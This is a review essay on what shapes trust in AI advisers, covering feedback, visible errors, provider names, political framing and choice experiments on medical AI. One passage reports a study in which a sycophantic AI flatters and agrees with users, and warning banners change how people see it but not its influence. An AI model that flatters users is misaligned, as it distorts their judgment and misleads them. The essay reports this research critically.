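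In the speed-dating experiment, by contrast, people who heard that the model was 60% or 70% accurate did not clearly follow it more than those who heard nothing about its accuracy. The tasks may explain the difference. Most people have some idea of what attraction looks like, but they can only guess which reviews are fake, and people who are guessing may rely on any sign that the model is competent.

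Raising people's trust in an AI also doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes two more experiments on speed dating, with 800 and 711 participants. Telling people whether the AI's predictions had been right raised their trust more than explaining how the AI worked, but both had only modest effects on how well people predicted.

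### Errors that people can recognise

Without feedback, people can judge an AI only by the mistakes they notice. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, tested how much this distorts their impressions. They showed 225 people the output of fictitious programs that sorted short texts by whether the writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Some texts were easy to sort, such as one asking for pockets and a hood, while others were impossible, such as one that mentioned only buying "a new cheap one".

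Three of the programs were right 73% of the time but made mistakes on different texts. People judged the program that failed on easy texts to be the least accurate, and the one that failed on impossible texts to be the most accurate. An assistant that fails only on hard questions will therefore seem more accurate than it is, and one that fails at easy tasks, such as counting the letters in a word, will seem less accurate.

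People spot some of a chatbot's medical mistakes more easily than others. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read fifteen chatbot answers about five health problems. Denecke and Gabarron classed ten of the answers as accurate and five as inaccurate, without asking a clinician to check. For each accurate answer, between 62% and 87% of participants agreed that it was accurate. Fewer accepted the inaccurate answers. Only 11% accepted one that said heartburn is never dangerous and told the patient to ignore it, but 36% accepted one that put a headache with disturbed vision down to eye strain or dehydration.

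Accuracy affected trust far more than any participant trait the study measured. Inaccurate answers scored two points lower than accurate ones on a seven-point trust scale, while age, gender, confidence in understanding health information and past use of chatbots made no significant difference.

The chatbot's tone had little effect because people tended to find it confident even when it hedged. Disclaimers did not reliably make people more cautious either. After answers with a disclaimer, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, compared with 41% to 88% after answers without one.

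These are weak tests of tone and disclaimers, because Denecke and Gabarron did not vary them independently of accuracy or the health problem. Participants also all read the answers in the same order and reported only what they would do. The differences between the wrong answers are more informative. Participants caught the careless mistake but missed the plausible one, which can do more harm when it concerns a dangerous symptom.

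People who are confident in their own knowledge are somewhat better at resisting an AI's false arguments. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and found that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's argument when it was true than when it was false. For people who were 50% confident, and so most needed advice, the difference was about one point. People who enjoyed careful thinking were also better at resisting false arguments, but people who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not.

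### When a track record works

People learn how accurate an AI is when they soon find out which of its answers were right. In the speed-dating experiments, a single summary after twenty predictions was enough to change behaviour, so feedback does not have to follow every answer. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or unclear. It may take years to find out whether advice on diet or a career was good, and someone who does not get a job cannot tell whether the cause was the cover letter the assistant wrote, the interview or a stronger candidate.

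People also need enough similar tasks to judge accuracy. The students could tell a perfect adviser from a hopeless one in four conversations, but real products differ by less. If one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the observed gap after twenty questions each has a standard error of about 11 points, so the worse one could easily be ahead. After a hundred questions each, the standard error is 5 points, and the difference is fairly clear. Someone who asks an assistant about recipes, tax and her daughter's homework sees only a few answers on each subject, and an update to the model may make the earlier answers a less reliable guide.

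When nobody supplies the right answer, users can learn how accurate an AI is only from the mistakes they recognise. Whether they recognise a mistake depends on what they know and what kind of mistake it is. Better models may remove the obvious errors first, which would make the remaining ones harder to notice.

The shopkeeper's sales forecasts meet all three conditions. She gets one every month, each is for the same shop, and the till shows how far off it was. A question about a clause in her lease meets none of them, so she has to rely on the provider's name and its claims about accuracy.

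## Does the provider's name change how an AI's advice is received?

Surveys can record what people think of the companies behind AI assistants, but testing whether those opinions change how people use advice requires experiments that vary the provider named on it. Researchers have run very few of these with the names of real AI companies.

### What users and non-users say

The most direct survey is *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026). In June 2026, 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month answered questions about eight assistants and ranked the providers they trusted. Zou recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users, who are younger and better educated than adults in general. The table shows how many people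 placed each assistant among the three they trusted most.

| Assistant | Share of the sample who knew it but had not used it in the past month | Ranked in the top three by people who knew it but did not use it | Ranked in the top three by its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13% | 54% | 78% |
| Gemini | 18% | 60% | not reported |
| Claude | 45% | 41% | 76% |

People seem to place some trust in an AI assistant simply because it is well known. More than half of the people who knew of ChatGPT or Gemini but didn't use them still ranked them in the top three, probably, Zou thinks, because OpenAI and Google are well-known names. The share of people ranking Claude in the top three was 35 points higher among its users than among non-users, compared with a 24-point gap for ChatGPT. Zou concludes that trust in the less famous assistants "has to be earned through use rather than inherited from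 reputation".

The figures support that conclusion less well than they seem to. Similar shares of Claude's and ChatGPT's own users trust them, at 76% and 78%. The gap between users and non-users is larger for Claude because fewer non-users trust it, so the gap could reflect how little non-users know about Claude as much as how good it is to use.

People are also more likely to use an assistant they already trust, which could explain why Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it in the top three, compared with 41% of non-users. About 43% of the people who knew Claude had used it in the past month, so about 56% of everyone who knew it ranked it in the top three. Suppose using Claude changes nobody's opinion, and 58% of the people who trust it go on to use it, compared with 23% of those who don't. The survey would then find the same 76% and 41%. Zou acknowledges that a single survey cannot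 separate this explanation from the possibility that using Claude raises trust, and suggests a trial or a study that follows people over time.

People who stop using an assistant cause a similar problem. Anyone who tried Claude, disliked it and stopped would probably count as a non-user, which lowers the non-users' figure and raises the users'. This could also explain why Zou's users are so trusting even though Jones and colleagues found that experience mostly lowers trust in AI advisers. Participants in the Jones study could not leave a bad adviser for a better one.

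Non-users also differ from one assistant to another. In a sample of AI users, those who know ChatGPT but don't use it have passed over the most popular assistant, perhaps because they distrust it, while most of those who know Claude but don't use it may never have tried it. The 54% for ChatGPT could therefore understate how much its name helps with people who have no strong opinion.

Comparing rankings from the same people avoids some of these difficulties. Of the 592 respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of the 535 who ranked both Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT ranked above Gemini by 60% to 40%, although non-users thought better of Gemini. That reversal would be surprising if reputation alone decided the rankings, so experience probably affects trust. But people who know several assistants well enough to rank them are unusual, and those who sought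 out a less famous one may have had a reason to prefer it.

These rankings are only loosely related to the weight people give advice. Zou introduces trust as a question of which provider will handle sensitive information responsibly. The shopkeeper might trust a company to keep her sales figures private but doubt its forecasts, or the reverse. Zou works for Profound, which sells companies help with how they appear in AI assistants' answers. The firm has no obvious reason to favor one assistant, though it benefits from interest in how people choose among them.

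A smaller survey, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), asked university students to rate ChatGPT on seven qualities, including expertise, predictability, ease of use and reputation, and used those ratings to predict their overall trust. Reputation was not a significant predictor once the analysis accounted for the other six. It may still influence trust indirectly, because a good reputation may be one reason students think ChatGPT is expert. All of the students rated the same famous product, so the survey cannot show whether a different name would change their trust.

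### Trust at home and abroad

People can also tell from a name where a company comes from. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. Between February and April 2025, participants rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust concerned competence, with items about accuracy and reliability, while affective trust concerned feelings, such as being willing to tell the assistant about one's emotional state.

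DeepSeek scored higher on affective trust (3.44 against 3.18) and slightly higher on cognitive trust (3.58 against 3.50). The preference for DeepSeek also depended on how much people trusted their government's handling of AI. The table compares people one standard deviation below and above the average on that measure.

| Trust in the government's handling of AI | Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | Affective trust in DeepSeek | Affective trust in ChatGPT |
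|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People who trusted the government trusted both assistants more, and DeepSeek's advantage appeared mainly among them. Huang and colleagues argue that confidence in the state carries over to companies it regulates. If so, people treat a company's name partly as a sign of its country, which has little to do with how often the company's answers are right.

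A survey of two real products cannot establish that, though. DeepSeek and ChatGPT give different answers, and DeepSeek may write better Chinese or have more information about life in China. People in mainland China need workarounds, such as software that disguises their location, to reach ChatGPT, and respondents who go to that trouble probably differ from other Chinese users. The sample was also mostly young students.

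### The same chatbot with two labels

In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, introduced 403 American adults to a supposedly new chatbot. Half read that it was DiscoveryAI, made by an American company, and half that it was ZhengheAI, made by a Chinese one. Both groups actually used the same product, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. They then debated it for three rounds with the chatbot, which always argued against them.

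Before the debate, people who thought the chatbot was Chinese rated its good intentions and integrity about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than people who thought it was American, but both groups rated its competence the same. After the debate, participants had moved an average of about 10 points toward the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference to how far they moved.

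Liu and colleagues also analyzed the 1,209 messages that participants wrote, in case people had resisted the Chinese chatbot in ways that the ratings missed. People conceded points to both chatbots equally often. Only ten messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and they were about as common under either label. The sample includes only participants who could later recall the chatbot's name and country, so forgetting the label does not explain the lack of a difference.

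Even so, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect that would matter. The test on the ratings ruled out only differences larger than 0.28 standard deviations (about 5 points, or half of the average movement), so a label that made the chatbot a quarter less persuasive could easily have gone unnoticed. The analysis of the messages was more precise and found almost no difference. But neither name had a history, so the experiment tested the effect of national origin and provides little evidence about fame.

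*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) used a well-known name, ChatGPT. In July 2025, 1,502 American adults read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice, for example about chest pain. The advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" described as a system trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system not built for clinical use.

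On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The differences between the two AI sources, both in credibility and in whether people thought the patient should follow the advice, were small enough to be due to chance. Given the sample sizes, ChatGPT's true advantage over the AI nurse in credibility was probably no more than about 0.2 points. The content of the advice mattered as much as its source. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46, while equally accurate advice that contradicted it scored 3.12.

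ChatGPT's name may still have had an effect. One AI source was famous and the other was a specialist, and the two advantages may have cancelled out. Landrum and colleagues suggest this, and also that people may already think general chatbots know enough medicine. To measure the effect of the famous name separately, they would have needed a third AI source, described as an unknown general chatbot.

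The two AI sources differed in one way. People who were more skeptical of doctors and medicine tended to think the AI nurse was more competent, but their skepticism was not significantly related to their view of ChatGPT. An unfamiliar name may leave people freer to imagine the adviser they would like, but the result was exploratory and the correlation was weak (0.18).

*Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) describes an experiment on whether people follow a digital financial adviser more closely when it belongs to a bank. The adviser recommends how to divide savings between cash, bonds and shares. Everyone gets the same recommendation, but some participants are told that the adviser belongs to a bank and others that it is independent. The experiment measures how far each person's final choice is from the recommendation. The February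 2026 draft states that its results are simulated placeholders, so it offers a useful design but no evidence yet about whether a bank's name helps. Participants also see the recommendation before making their own choice, so the design would show how close they end up to the advice but not how much weight they gave it.

### What people want from a company

If providers' names affect trust, it matters what people value in the companies behind them. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had participants judge short descriptions of AI companies that varied in five characteristics, each at three levels: how openly the company explained its technology, whether it sought and acted on public feedback, whether it followed outside standards, how good its data were and how reliable its technology was.

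Openness and concern for the public increased trust the most, and outside standards also helped. Data quality and technical performance mattered less. Prissé and colleagues say this is because participants assumed the technology would work well enough for their limited needs. That may be fair for someone who wants help with a birthday message, but it is risky for the shopkeeper, since an open and public-spirited company can still produce poor forecasts. Someone who says in a survey that she trusts a provider may therefore mean only that she approves of how it behaves.

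### When a name takes a political side

The strongest evidence that a provider's reputation affects its influence comes from politics. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

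All participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and the model was the same throughout. The groups differed in what they saw beforehand. One saw a blank screen. Another read that AI systems can have biases, with no mention of which side they favor, and that companies try to correct them. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward sources from the opposing political party. The fourth saw a stronger version of that message, which added information about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

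On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the group that saw a blank screen, 0.93 after the milder party message and 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger message therefore cut persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of people who gave up the belief altogether fell from 34% to 22%.

People who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign that the message made people want to defend their side, rather than dismiss the source without listening.

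Democrats and Republicans each read that ChatGPT leaned toward the other party, and the message reduced ChatGPT's influence on both groups. Some discounting would be sensible if ChatGPT really were slanted, but the message cannot have been accurate for both groups. In this experiment, it also kept people attached to beliefs that most economists think are wrong.

The study is unusual because it changes a provider's reputation but not its name. Label experiments usually change the name and let people supply the reputation they associate with it. The 28% is therefore an estimate of the effect one piece of hostile publicity can have on a famous assistant when the subject is political, measured minutes later. The experiment does not show how long the effect lasts or whether it would extend to a question about gift boxes.

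*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of real AI providers' names. Users of the social network X can ask two chatbots whether a post is true: Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, and one from the search company Perplexity. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which chatbot had written the fact-check, their responses to Grok divided along party lines, but their responses to Perplexity did not.

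One provider's name mattered because people had political feelings about it. Users of X already choose between AI fact-checkers along party lines. Renault and colleagues analyzed almost 1.7 million fact-check requests from February to September 2025 and found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

People had little reason to prefer Grok or Perplexity for accuracy. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7% of the time, a difference too small to mean much with so few posts. The human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. But the two chatbots often disagreed, and in 13.6% of the cases that both judged, one called a claim true and the other false. Someone who chooses between them by their politics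 will therefore sometimes get a different answer than the other chatbot would have given.

People do not always resist advice from a chatbot whose politics differ from their own. In the first of two experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, discussed four with a left-leaning chatbot and four with a right-leaning one, then rated the headlines again. Both chatbots ran on the same OpenAI model but had different political instructions and searched different news outlets. Participants saw a few of those outlets, such as *The Guardian* or Fox News, and could infer the rest.

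In this experiment and a second one, in which 293 people chose their own chatbot, trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose even when the chatbot's politics were far from the user's. The main exception was that a politically distant chatbot raised trust less in true headlines that favored the other side. People also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion. Because the two chatbots gave different answers, the experiments do not isolate the effect of the affiliation, but they suggest that people still take in much of what a politically distant chatbot tells them.

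### Trusting a provider and following its advice

In several of these results, a label changed people's reported opinion of an adviser more than it changed what they did with the advice. Labeling the chatbot American or Chinese changed ratings of its good intentions but not how far its advice moved people. In the health experiment, the source of the advice explained about 3% of the variation in how credible people found it and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought the patient should follow it.

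*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is another example. All 2,610 participants talked to the same sycophantic AI, which tended to agree with users and flatter them. They did so under a banner that gave no warning, disclosed only that it was an AI, or cautioned them in one of two ways about how it might behave. In the study, the labels affected how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

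People may say they trust a famous provider's AI more yet give its advice only slightly more weight, partly because a small difference in expected accuracy barely changes the best weight. Suppose a shopkeeper's sales forecasts have an error spread of 20 boxes. She thinks an unknown assistant's forecasts have the same spread, so she gives its advice a weight of 0.5. She believes a famous assistant's errors are 10% smaller, with a spread of 18, so the best weight on its advice is 400/(400 + 324), or 0.55. If she expected to sell 100 boxes and both assistants forecast 150, she would order 125 on the unknown assistant's advice and about 128 on the famous one's. She would still pick the famous assistant if a survey asked which she trusted more.

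Conversation may also make the provider's name matter less. In experiments by Jones et al., an adviser persuaded far more students in conversation than with a one-line answer. He et al. similarly suggest that a bare "true" or "false" from a fact-checker leaves people with only the source to judge by, whereas a chatbot supplies reasons, evidence and answers to follow-up questions. If this is right, names should matter most when the advice is short and unexplained. None of these studies tested this by varying the name and the length of the advice together.

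The political experiment is an exception. The stronger message attacking ChatGPT reduced ChatGPT's effect on people's beliefs by about 0.24 standard deviations, but reduced their general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10. The comparison is imperfect because the trust question covered all chatbots, while the message attacked only ChatGPT. Still, a researcher who relied on the trust question would have underestimated how much influence ChatGPT lost.

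The difference between this message and the warnings about sycophancy may lie in what people wanted to believe. A partisan who learns that an assistant favors the other side has a reason to resist when it contradicts her, but someone whose assistant keeps agreeing with her has no such reason, even when a banner tells her to be careful. This is a guess based on two experiments that differ in many other ways, but it would explain why a name's effect on advice depends on whether the advice is welcome.

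### Comparisons that are missing a group

People often cite GPT-5's launch as a lesson about names. When OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT, and many users complained that GPT-5 was cold compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within about a day. In two later tests, people chose between the two models without knowing which was which.

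Surge AI (2025), a company that supplies AI developers with human evaluations, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations in which both GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and rated the rest a tie. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, about 42 conversations, roughly one time in eight. The conversations also covered topics where personality matters, such as venting and sensitive life advice, and included no science or difficult reasoning.

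The other test was a public website by an anonymous developer, which VentureBeat (2025) described about two weeks after the launch. Visitors voted between pairs of unlabeled answers and learned at the end which model they had favored. A slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5. They were self-selected, and people may be more inclined to post a result that surprises them.

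The two tests give weak and conflicting evidence about which model people liked, and almost none about the effect of names. To show that the name "GPT-4o" made people like its answers more, researchers would also need a group who judged the same answers with the names visible, which neither test had. Both models came from OpenAI, so even with that group, the tests would have measured attachment to a model rather than to a provider.

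In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They always knew which model had written each answer, because the study was meant to capture the influence of brand recognition. But no group judged the answers blind, so the study cannot separate the influence of the brand from the quality of the answers. The models were also not equivalent, since ChatGPT was represented by GPT-5.2 Pro, a top model, and Claude by Haiku, the smallest in its family.

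A better experiment would show everyone the same two answers, with the correct names for some people, swapped names for others and no names for the rest. Researchers have done this with AI models as the judges, as in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), but published versions with people judging answers from rival companies' AIs are hard to find. None of the earlier experiments on advice from ChatGPT compared it with another company's AI.

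Measuring the weight of advice under each name would take a fairly large experiment. If people's average weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, then a study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two names needs

people per name = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / *d*²

For a difference of 0.1, at the low end of the gaps that Logg and colleagues found between algorithms and people, this gives about 140 people per name. For a difference of 0.05, as in the shopkeeper's case, it gives about 565. Showing each participant both names would require fewer people, but it would encourage them to compare the names, which might exaggerate an effect that is smaller when someone uses only one assistant at a time.

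## How much does a name count when accuracy is stated beside it?

In a label experiment, people see a name and have to guess how accurate the source is. A choice experiment, also called a conjoint, tells them both the name and the accuracy. Researchers describe two or more hypothetical options using the same list of features, set each feature at random and ask people which option they would take. A famous name appears beside poor accuracy as often as beside good accuracy, so researchers can measure the effects of name and accuracy separately.

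Suppose the shopkeeper and many other people choose between pairs of AI assistants described on cards. Each card gives the maker (famous or unknown), the share of past forecasts that were right (70% or 90%) and the monthly price ($10 or $20). One pair might be a famous assistant at 70% and $10 and an unknown one at 90% and $20. Thousands of these choices show how often people pick a card with a famous maker. If they pick 56% of the famous cards and 44% of the unknown ones, the name's effect is 12 percentage points.

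This number is the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one feature changes and everything else varies as before. It understates the effect of a famous name against an unknown one, because in half of the pairs both makers are famous or both are unknown, so fame favors neither assistant. For the overall figures to be 56% and 44%, people must choose the famous assistant 62% of the time when only one of the two is famous.

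### A rash and a famous clinic

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, they visit a medical facility where a booth photographs the rash and an AI gives a first diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of these visits, all at the same price, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

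The visits varied in how well the AI performed, what the patient learned about its training data and whether a clinician was present. They also varied in whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, had approved the AI, and whether the local hospital or the Mayo Clinic had certified it. Bracic and colleagues chose the Mayo Clinic, an American medical center, because its brand is well respected.

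| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance that people chose the visit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
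| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 |

The biggest difference in performance counted nearly three times as much as the Mayo Clinic's certification. Trust ratings followed almost the same pattern. When people explained their first choice in their own words, they mentioned the AI's performance most often (26%), followed by the clinician (23%).

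Mayo's advantage over the local hospital was only about 3 points, with a margin of error from 2 to 5. If the effects add up, about 53% of people would choose a visit with only Mayo's certificate over one with only the local hospital's. Fame may not fully explain even this small difference. Patients may think that Mayo has better experts, or that the local hospital can better judge whether the AI works on people like them.

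Mayo was also named as the AI's certifier, not its provider, and the visits never mentioned who had built the AI. Because a certifier vouches for someone else's product, the 11.1 points are evidence of how much a respected name can add beside a statement of accuracy, but not of how much "OpenAI" or "Google" would add as the name of the provider.

### Big and small differences in accuracy

The 32.5 points are the difference between an AI that outperforms specialists and one that is worse than a general practitioner. Few people choosing between popular assistants face such a large gap. In the same experiment, moving from a general practitioner's level to a specialist's added 5.7 points, and moving from there to better than a specialist added 7.7. Each step added less than Mayo's certificate, which was worth 11.1 points. Together they added 13.4 points, only slightly more than the certificate.

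So accuracy can be the most important feature overall and still matter less than the name in a particular choice. If the shopkeeper's two assistants are both good, a modest difference in accuracy may not outweigh a name she respects.

For *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked 596 people in Singapore to choose among hypothetical hospital AI systems, three at a time. They measured each feature's relative importance as the gap between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of all the features' gaps, so the results depend on the range of levels tested. The quality of the AI's suggestions accounted for only about 9%, compared with 31.5% for whether the doctor or the AI was responsible for the decision, 27.7% for whether anyone could explain the suggestions, and 15.9% for whether developers had tested the system for discrimination.

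Toh and colleagues conclude that explainability, human oversight and fairness matter more to people than having AI outperform doctors. But the AI's quality ranged only from "as good as a doctor's" to "much better than a doctor's", so the result may not hold for an AI that is worse than a doctor, even if a doctor could explain its suggestions.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 choice-experiment studies of AI in health care. Effectiveness, which includes diagnostic accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 applications they compared. They also warn that the range of values tested can affect how important a feature appears. In one study, accuracy varied from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis varied only from 0 to 30 minutes, which could have made speed look less important than it is.

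The review by Zhang and colleagues sorted 163 features into categories such as privacy, cost and response time, but had no category for brand or provider reputation. Accuracy therefore ranked first mostly in experiments that did not test it against a well-known name.

### Who owns the AI

*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) varied both the AI's owner and its accuracy. In this Australian experiment, 802 people eligible for screening each made ten choices between screening programs. The AI was more accurate than 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of radiologists. It belonged to an international company or an Australian company, both of which made a profit from it, or to the Australian Department of Health, which did not.

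Pearce and colleagues report a weight for each feature, and the difference between two programs' total weights gives the chance that people prefer one to the other. Raising the accuracy comparison from 75% of radiologists to all of them adds 0.55, so about 63% of people would choose the more accurate AI if the programs were otherwise identical. The gap between the Department of Health and the international company is larger, at 0.84, so about 70% would choose the department's AI.

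In this experiment, the owner mattered more than the full range of accuracy offered. Profit explained only part of this. The Australian company was ahead of the international one by 0.55 even though both made a profit, so the owner's nationality mattered as much as the difference between beating 75% of radiologists and beating all of them. Like the preference for DeepSeek over ChatGPT among Chinese users who trust their government's handling of AI, this preference was not about fame.

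Pearce and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their patterns of choice. The 40% they call "accuracy above all" had no strong preference about the owner. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and 18% were concerned about it. An average effect could therefore hide that a name matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the review's count. Zhang and colleagues list effectiveness as the experiment's most important feature, but both the owner and the AI's role in the screening program had larger overall weights than accuracy.

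Professional buyers may care less about who makes a product. In *Physicians' preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, Zhang and colleagues report a choice experiment with 114 German radiologists. The radiologists would pay €5.16 more for a tool that saved a lot of time than for one that saved little, but only €0.02 more for a tool from a manufacturer of imaging machines than for one from a supplier of radiology software. The experiment compared types of company, however, so a radiologist might still pay more for a particular manufacturer she trusts.

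*Choosing the Future of Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, covers an influence closer to reputation. In the study, 1,705 people chose between AI tools for education that varied in nine features, including cost, speed and depth of explanation. Even though participants had information about the accuracy of the answers, the "subjective norm", psychologists' term for what the people who matter to someone think she should do, was one of the two most influential features, along with accuracy itself. Approval from friends or teachers is not the same as a company's fame, but both come from other people's opinions.

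None of these experiments puts the name of a real AI company beside an accuracy figure. Zou's survey of people who use AI assistants included a choice experiment, but it varied the price and three ways of handling users' data. People would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to stop humans from reading their conversations. A trial preregistered by Lee and Yang (2026), *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, is more promising. They planned to have about 5,000 US adults make ten choices each between assistants that vary in provider type, performance, access conditions and monthly fee. Half would also see an assistant from a public institution.

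No results seem to have appeared by December 2026. The registration lists provider types but no company names, so the trial may reveal more about public and private assistants than about famous and unknown ones. The trial lets people choose "None", unlike the experiment about the rash, where everyone had to pick one of the two visits. A name might persuade someone to use an assistant at all without making her prefer it to another, and a forced choice cannot detect that.

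### Device labels and traffic lights

People could also judge an AI product by an official label, like the nutrition label on food. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. They showed 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels and asked which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. Participants read that the same company had made both devices, so its name could not affect their choice.

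| Information on the label | Effect on which device people trusted more (points) | Effect on which device people would use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, compared with no mention | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High performance, compared with low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| A clinician checks the results, compared with no mention | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| What the AI adds to usual care, compared with no mention | 14.1 | 15.6 |
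| Endorsement by medical experts, compared with no mention | 7.3 | 9.0 |

Regulatory approval had the largest effect on trust but only the fourth largest on use. Again, the factors that made people say they trusted an adviser differed from those that made them use it. Expert endorsement, the factor closest to reputation here, counted for about half as much as performance.

Performance raised trust by 22 points among patients who found health information easy to read and by 11 among the others. Official approval also had a smaller effect on the others, at 14 points against 25, so the results don't suggest that people who struggle with the figures rely on approval instead. They may have chosen less consistently, which shrinks every effect.

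Labels on a product could also build or damage its maker's reputation. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested this with 100 German speakers and 16 invented brands of smart fridges and voice assistants. Most products carried a green, yellow or red traffic light showing how well they supposedly met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, and the rest carried no label. The light summed up several qualities, so it was not a measure of accuracy.

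People trusted products with better labels more, and were more willing to use them and to pay more for them. Advertising slogans made no difference. When participants saw the logos again at the end and rated the brands, the labels had not affected their ratings. The data were about 25 times more likely if labels have no effect on brand ratings than if they have one.

If this held generally, good products would do little for a company's reputation, and a brand could not come to reflect its track record. But the experiment is a weak test of that, because participants saw each brand with its label only once, among 15 others. Pfeuffer notes that a single pairing is rarely enough to change opinions of a brand, and some participants may not have remembered which logo had the green light. A user who talks to the same assistant every day has far more chances to connect its name with its performance.

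People rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light. Pfeuffer sees this as a bias that leads to unjustified trust or distrust, and as an argument for compulsory labels. But the ratings look more reasonable than that. Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random, so a missing label carried no information, and someone who knows nothing about a product has no better guess than the middle. If labels were voluntary, companies with a red light would have reason to leave them off, and rating unlabeled products as average would be too generous.

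People do not always assume an AI is average when information about it is missing. In the experiment about the rash, participants treated an AI whose training data was not described the same as one trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients. They may have suspected that the undescribed data was just as skewed, or they may not have minded skewed data.

### When accuracy is unknown

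Participants in choice experiments receive accuracy as a fact. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), for example, they read on a card that a hiring system wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants, and they don't have to wonder who measured this or how. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that patients rarely receive information about an AI's performance. Users of AI assistants are in a similar position, since published test scores seldom cover the questions they ask.

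Much of a name's value lies in what it suggests about accuracy. Someone who knows and believes an adviser's accuracy no longer needs the name to estimate it, so the name can add only other things, such as a belief that the company will fix its mistakes. A choice experiment that states accuracy therefore measures what a name is worth to people who already know the accuracy, which may be much less than it is worth to everyone else.

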